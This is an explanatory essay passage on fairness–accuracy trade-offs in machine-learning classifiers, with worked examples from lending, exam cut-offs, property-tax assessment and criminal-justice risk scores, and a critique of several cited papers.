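Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit record and 60 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 20 who seem most reliable, of whom 18 repay. The lender's files show a repayment rate of 90% for this credit record, although only 53% of the 80 rejected applicants would have repaid. A model trained on the files would overestimate how many of those 80 would repay. If past officers were stricter with one group, the error would also differ between groups.

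Selective labels make it particularly hard to measure how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy, because the constraint often changes decisions about people the organisation used to reject. Testing a model on past borrowers reveals little about how accurate it is for those people. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

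### When the features are less informative for one group

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the labels are correct and attribute the trade-off to the features. They suppose that a classifier using people's true abilities could be both fair and as accurate as possible, but that the observed features are a noisier measure of ability for the disadvantaged group.

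*Chernoff information* measures how well the features separate people with and without the outcome, and approximates how small the best classifier's error can be. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is the square of the distance between their averages, divided by 8. In one example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Chernoff information is therefore 2 for the advantaged group and 9/8 for the disadvantaged group.

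If half of each group is qualified, the best cut-off for each group lies halfway between the average scores of its qualified and unqualified members, which is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cut-offs, 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 equalizes recall, but 15.9% of the group's unqualified people then pass, and its overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

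Dutta and colleagues prove that one can always construct "ideal" data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, the ideal data would give unqualified people in the disadvantaged group an average score of 0, which would make 2 the best cut-off for everyone. Dutta and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

That conclusion is much less convincing for noisy features than for biased labels. In the hiring example, the appraisals were false, so measured accuracy was misleading. But in the exam example the labels are true, and a cut-off of 2 passes more unqualified people. Moving their scores to 0 in an imaginary dataset does not change the people themselves. Many ideal datasets also satisfy the theorem, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, so its existence proof does not show which one, if any, describes people's true abilities.

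They propose collecting better features. An extra feature improves the separation exactly when it adds information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the exam example, they add a second test on which qualified people in the disadvantaged group score one point higher on average than unqualified people. With equal recall, this lowers the group's error from 9.1% to 7.3%.

### Noise, bias and variance

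Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to decide whether an organisation needs more records, better features or a different model. They divide each group's average error into three parts:

- *Noise* is the error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes with the available features.
- *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because a typical model of the chosen kind differs from the Bayes-optimal classifier, for example because it is too simple.
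- *Variance* is the error that arises because models trained on different samples make different predictions.

With $N$, $B$ and $V$ for the three parts, the disparity is

$$\big|(N_A-N_B)+(B_A-B_B)+(V_A-V_B)\big|.$$

Suppose the error rate is 15% in group A and 25% in group B, and the ten-point gap consists of two points of noise, three of bias and five of variance. More training records could remove the part due to variance, a more flexible model could remove the part due to bias, and only new features could remove the part due to noise. All of these changes would make predictions for group B more accurate, whereas a fairness constraint could close the gap by making group A's predictions worse.

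In the Adult data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Both error rates also fell. Extrapolating curves fitted to these results gives estimated gaps, with unlimited data, of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. A model trained on most of the dataset already had gaps of about 6 and 8 points, so more records would do little to narrow the false positive gap. These estimates are rough, since the false negative rate for women alone had a margin of error of more than 6 points.

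Better features might reduce the remaining gap. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-income women but only 16% of high-income men. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories could help the model identify these women.

They exclude label bias from their analysis, and neither remedy would fix it. In the hiring example, collecting more appraisals from the same managers would only give the model more evidence for rejecting everyone in group B.

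### Property taxes as a test

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, by Smith, Harvey and colleagues, tests whether better features improve accuracy and fairness together. US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. Estimates based on few features tend towards the average, so they are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Owners of cheap homes therefore pay too large a share of the tax. The researchers define fairness as the absence of this pattern and accuracy as closeness to the actual sale price. They used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties.

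In each experiment, they trained one model per county with fewer features and another with more, then tested both on the most recent year of sales:

| | More property features | Census data on the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Linear, with three property features | Random forest, with the county's existing estimates |
| Added information | 1 to 12 further property features | Neighbourhood traits such as income and education |
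| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

Joint gains were far more common than trade-offs, but most counties did not have significant changes in both measures. Even in the census experiment, only 14% of the 1,619 counties had a significant joint gain.

For one of the paper's fairness measures, algebra explains much of the pattern. If two models have the same average error and all values are in logarithms, then

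$$\text{gain in fairness}\ \propto\ \text{increase in variance of estimates}+\text{reduction in mean squared error}.$$

Useful new features usually make the estimates more varied and more accurate, and both changes increase fairness. A more accurate model can be less fair only if its estimates vary less. Accuracy can also rise while fairness falls when a county corrects only some of its errors. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their estimates four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct overestimates for expensive homes and leave overestimates for cheap homes uncorrected.

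The experiments did not impose a fairness constraint, so they do not measure how much one would reduce accuracy. The researchers also accept that trade-offs may be more common for better models.

Sale prices are an imperfect record of value too. The paper cites evidence that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. Matching estimates to sale prices would reproduce that discount, but the researchers argue it would still lower taxes for owners whose homes the county now values too highly relative to their price. Sale prices also exist only for homes that sell. In ten counties, the researchers gave more weight to sales in neighbourhoods where few homes sell. The direction of the results changed in only one case, but a fifth of the estimates gained or lost statistical significance.

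### Who bears the cost in criminal justice

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use label bias to challenge the claim that fair risk scores endanger the public. They dispute, for example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate that demographic parity would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%. They argue that such estimates measure accuracy in predicting arrests, whereas the public cares about crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a fairness constraint may make scores less accurate at predicting arrests without making them less accurate at predicting crime.

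Their argument also rests on experiments with the COMPAS data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score in the data, and this ratio rose to 2.66 in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on it. Imposing demographic parity lowered accuracy by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. However, the outcome being predicted was COMPAS's own score, divided into low and high risk, so "accuracy" meant agreement with COMPAS. A model could agree with COMPAS much less and still predict crime just as well.

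Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then compared the predictions with two-year reoffending records, after allowing for the error that Barenstein found:

| | Black defendants, before / after | Other defendants, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 63 / 2 | 27 / 1 |
| False positives | 107 / 250 | 124 / 171 |
| All errors | 170 / 252 | 151 / 172 |

The paper defines a false positive as a person wrongly labelled high risk. On that definition, the fair model wrongly flags 190 more people, most of them Black. But the paper's interpretation of the fall in false negatives, that low-risk people almost never get a high-risk label, fits the opposite definition. On that reading, the fair model labels 190 more reoffenders as low risk, the danger that critics describe. Under either definition, total errors rise by about a third, and Black defendants account for four fifths of the increase. The records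 are also based on arrests, so they cannot show whether the fair model predicts crime better or worse.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite work on less discriminatory algorithms to argue that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives, but this is true only for a model below the frontier.

Whether demographic parity makes the public less safe depends on how often crimes lead to arrest in each group. Suppose it leads a court to detain a white defendant with a 20% risk of arrest for a violent crime instead of a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If police make an arrest for the same share of crimes in both groups, the court frees the more dangerous defendant, which harms future victims and the white defendant. If crimes by white offenders lead to arrest only two thirds as often as crimes by Black offenders, the two defendants are equally dangerous and the switch doesn't affect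 public safety. If the ratio is lower still, the unconstrained rule detains the less dangerous defendant, so keeping it harms Black defendants and victims of unrecorded crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, nobody can establish that the rates are equal either, so their argument makes the loss in public safety uncertain but does not show that it is zero.
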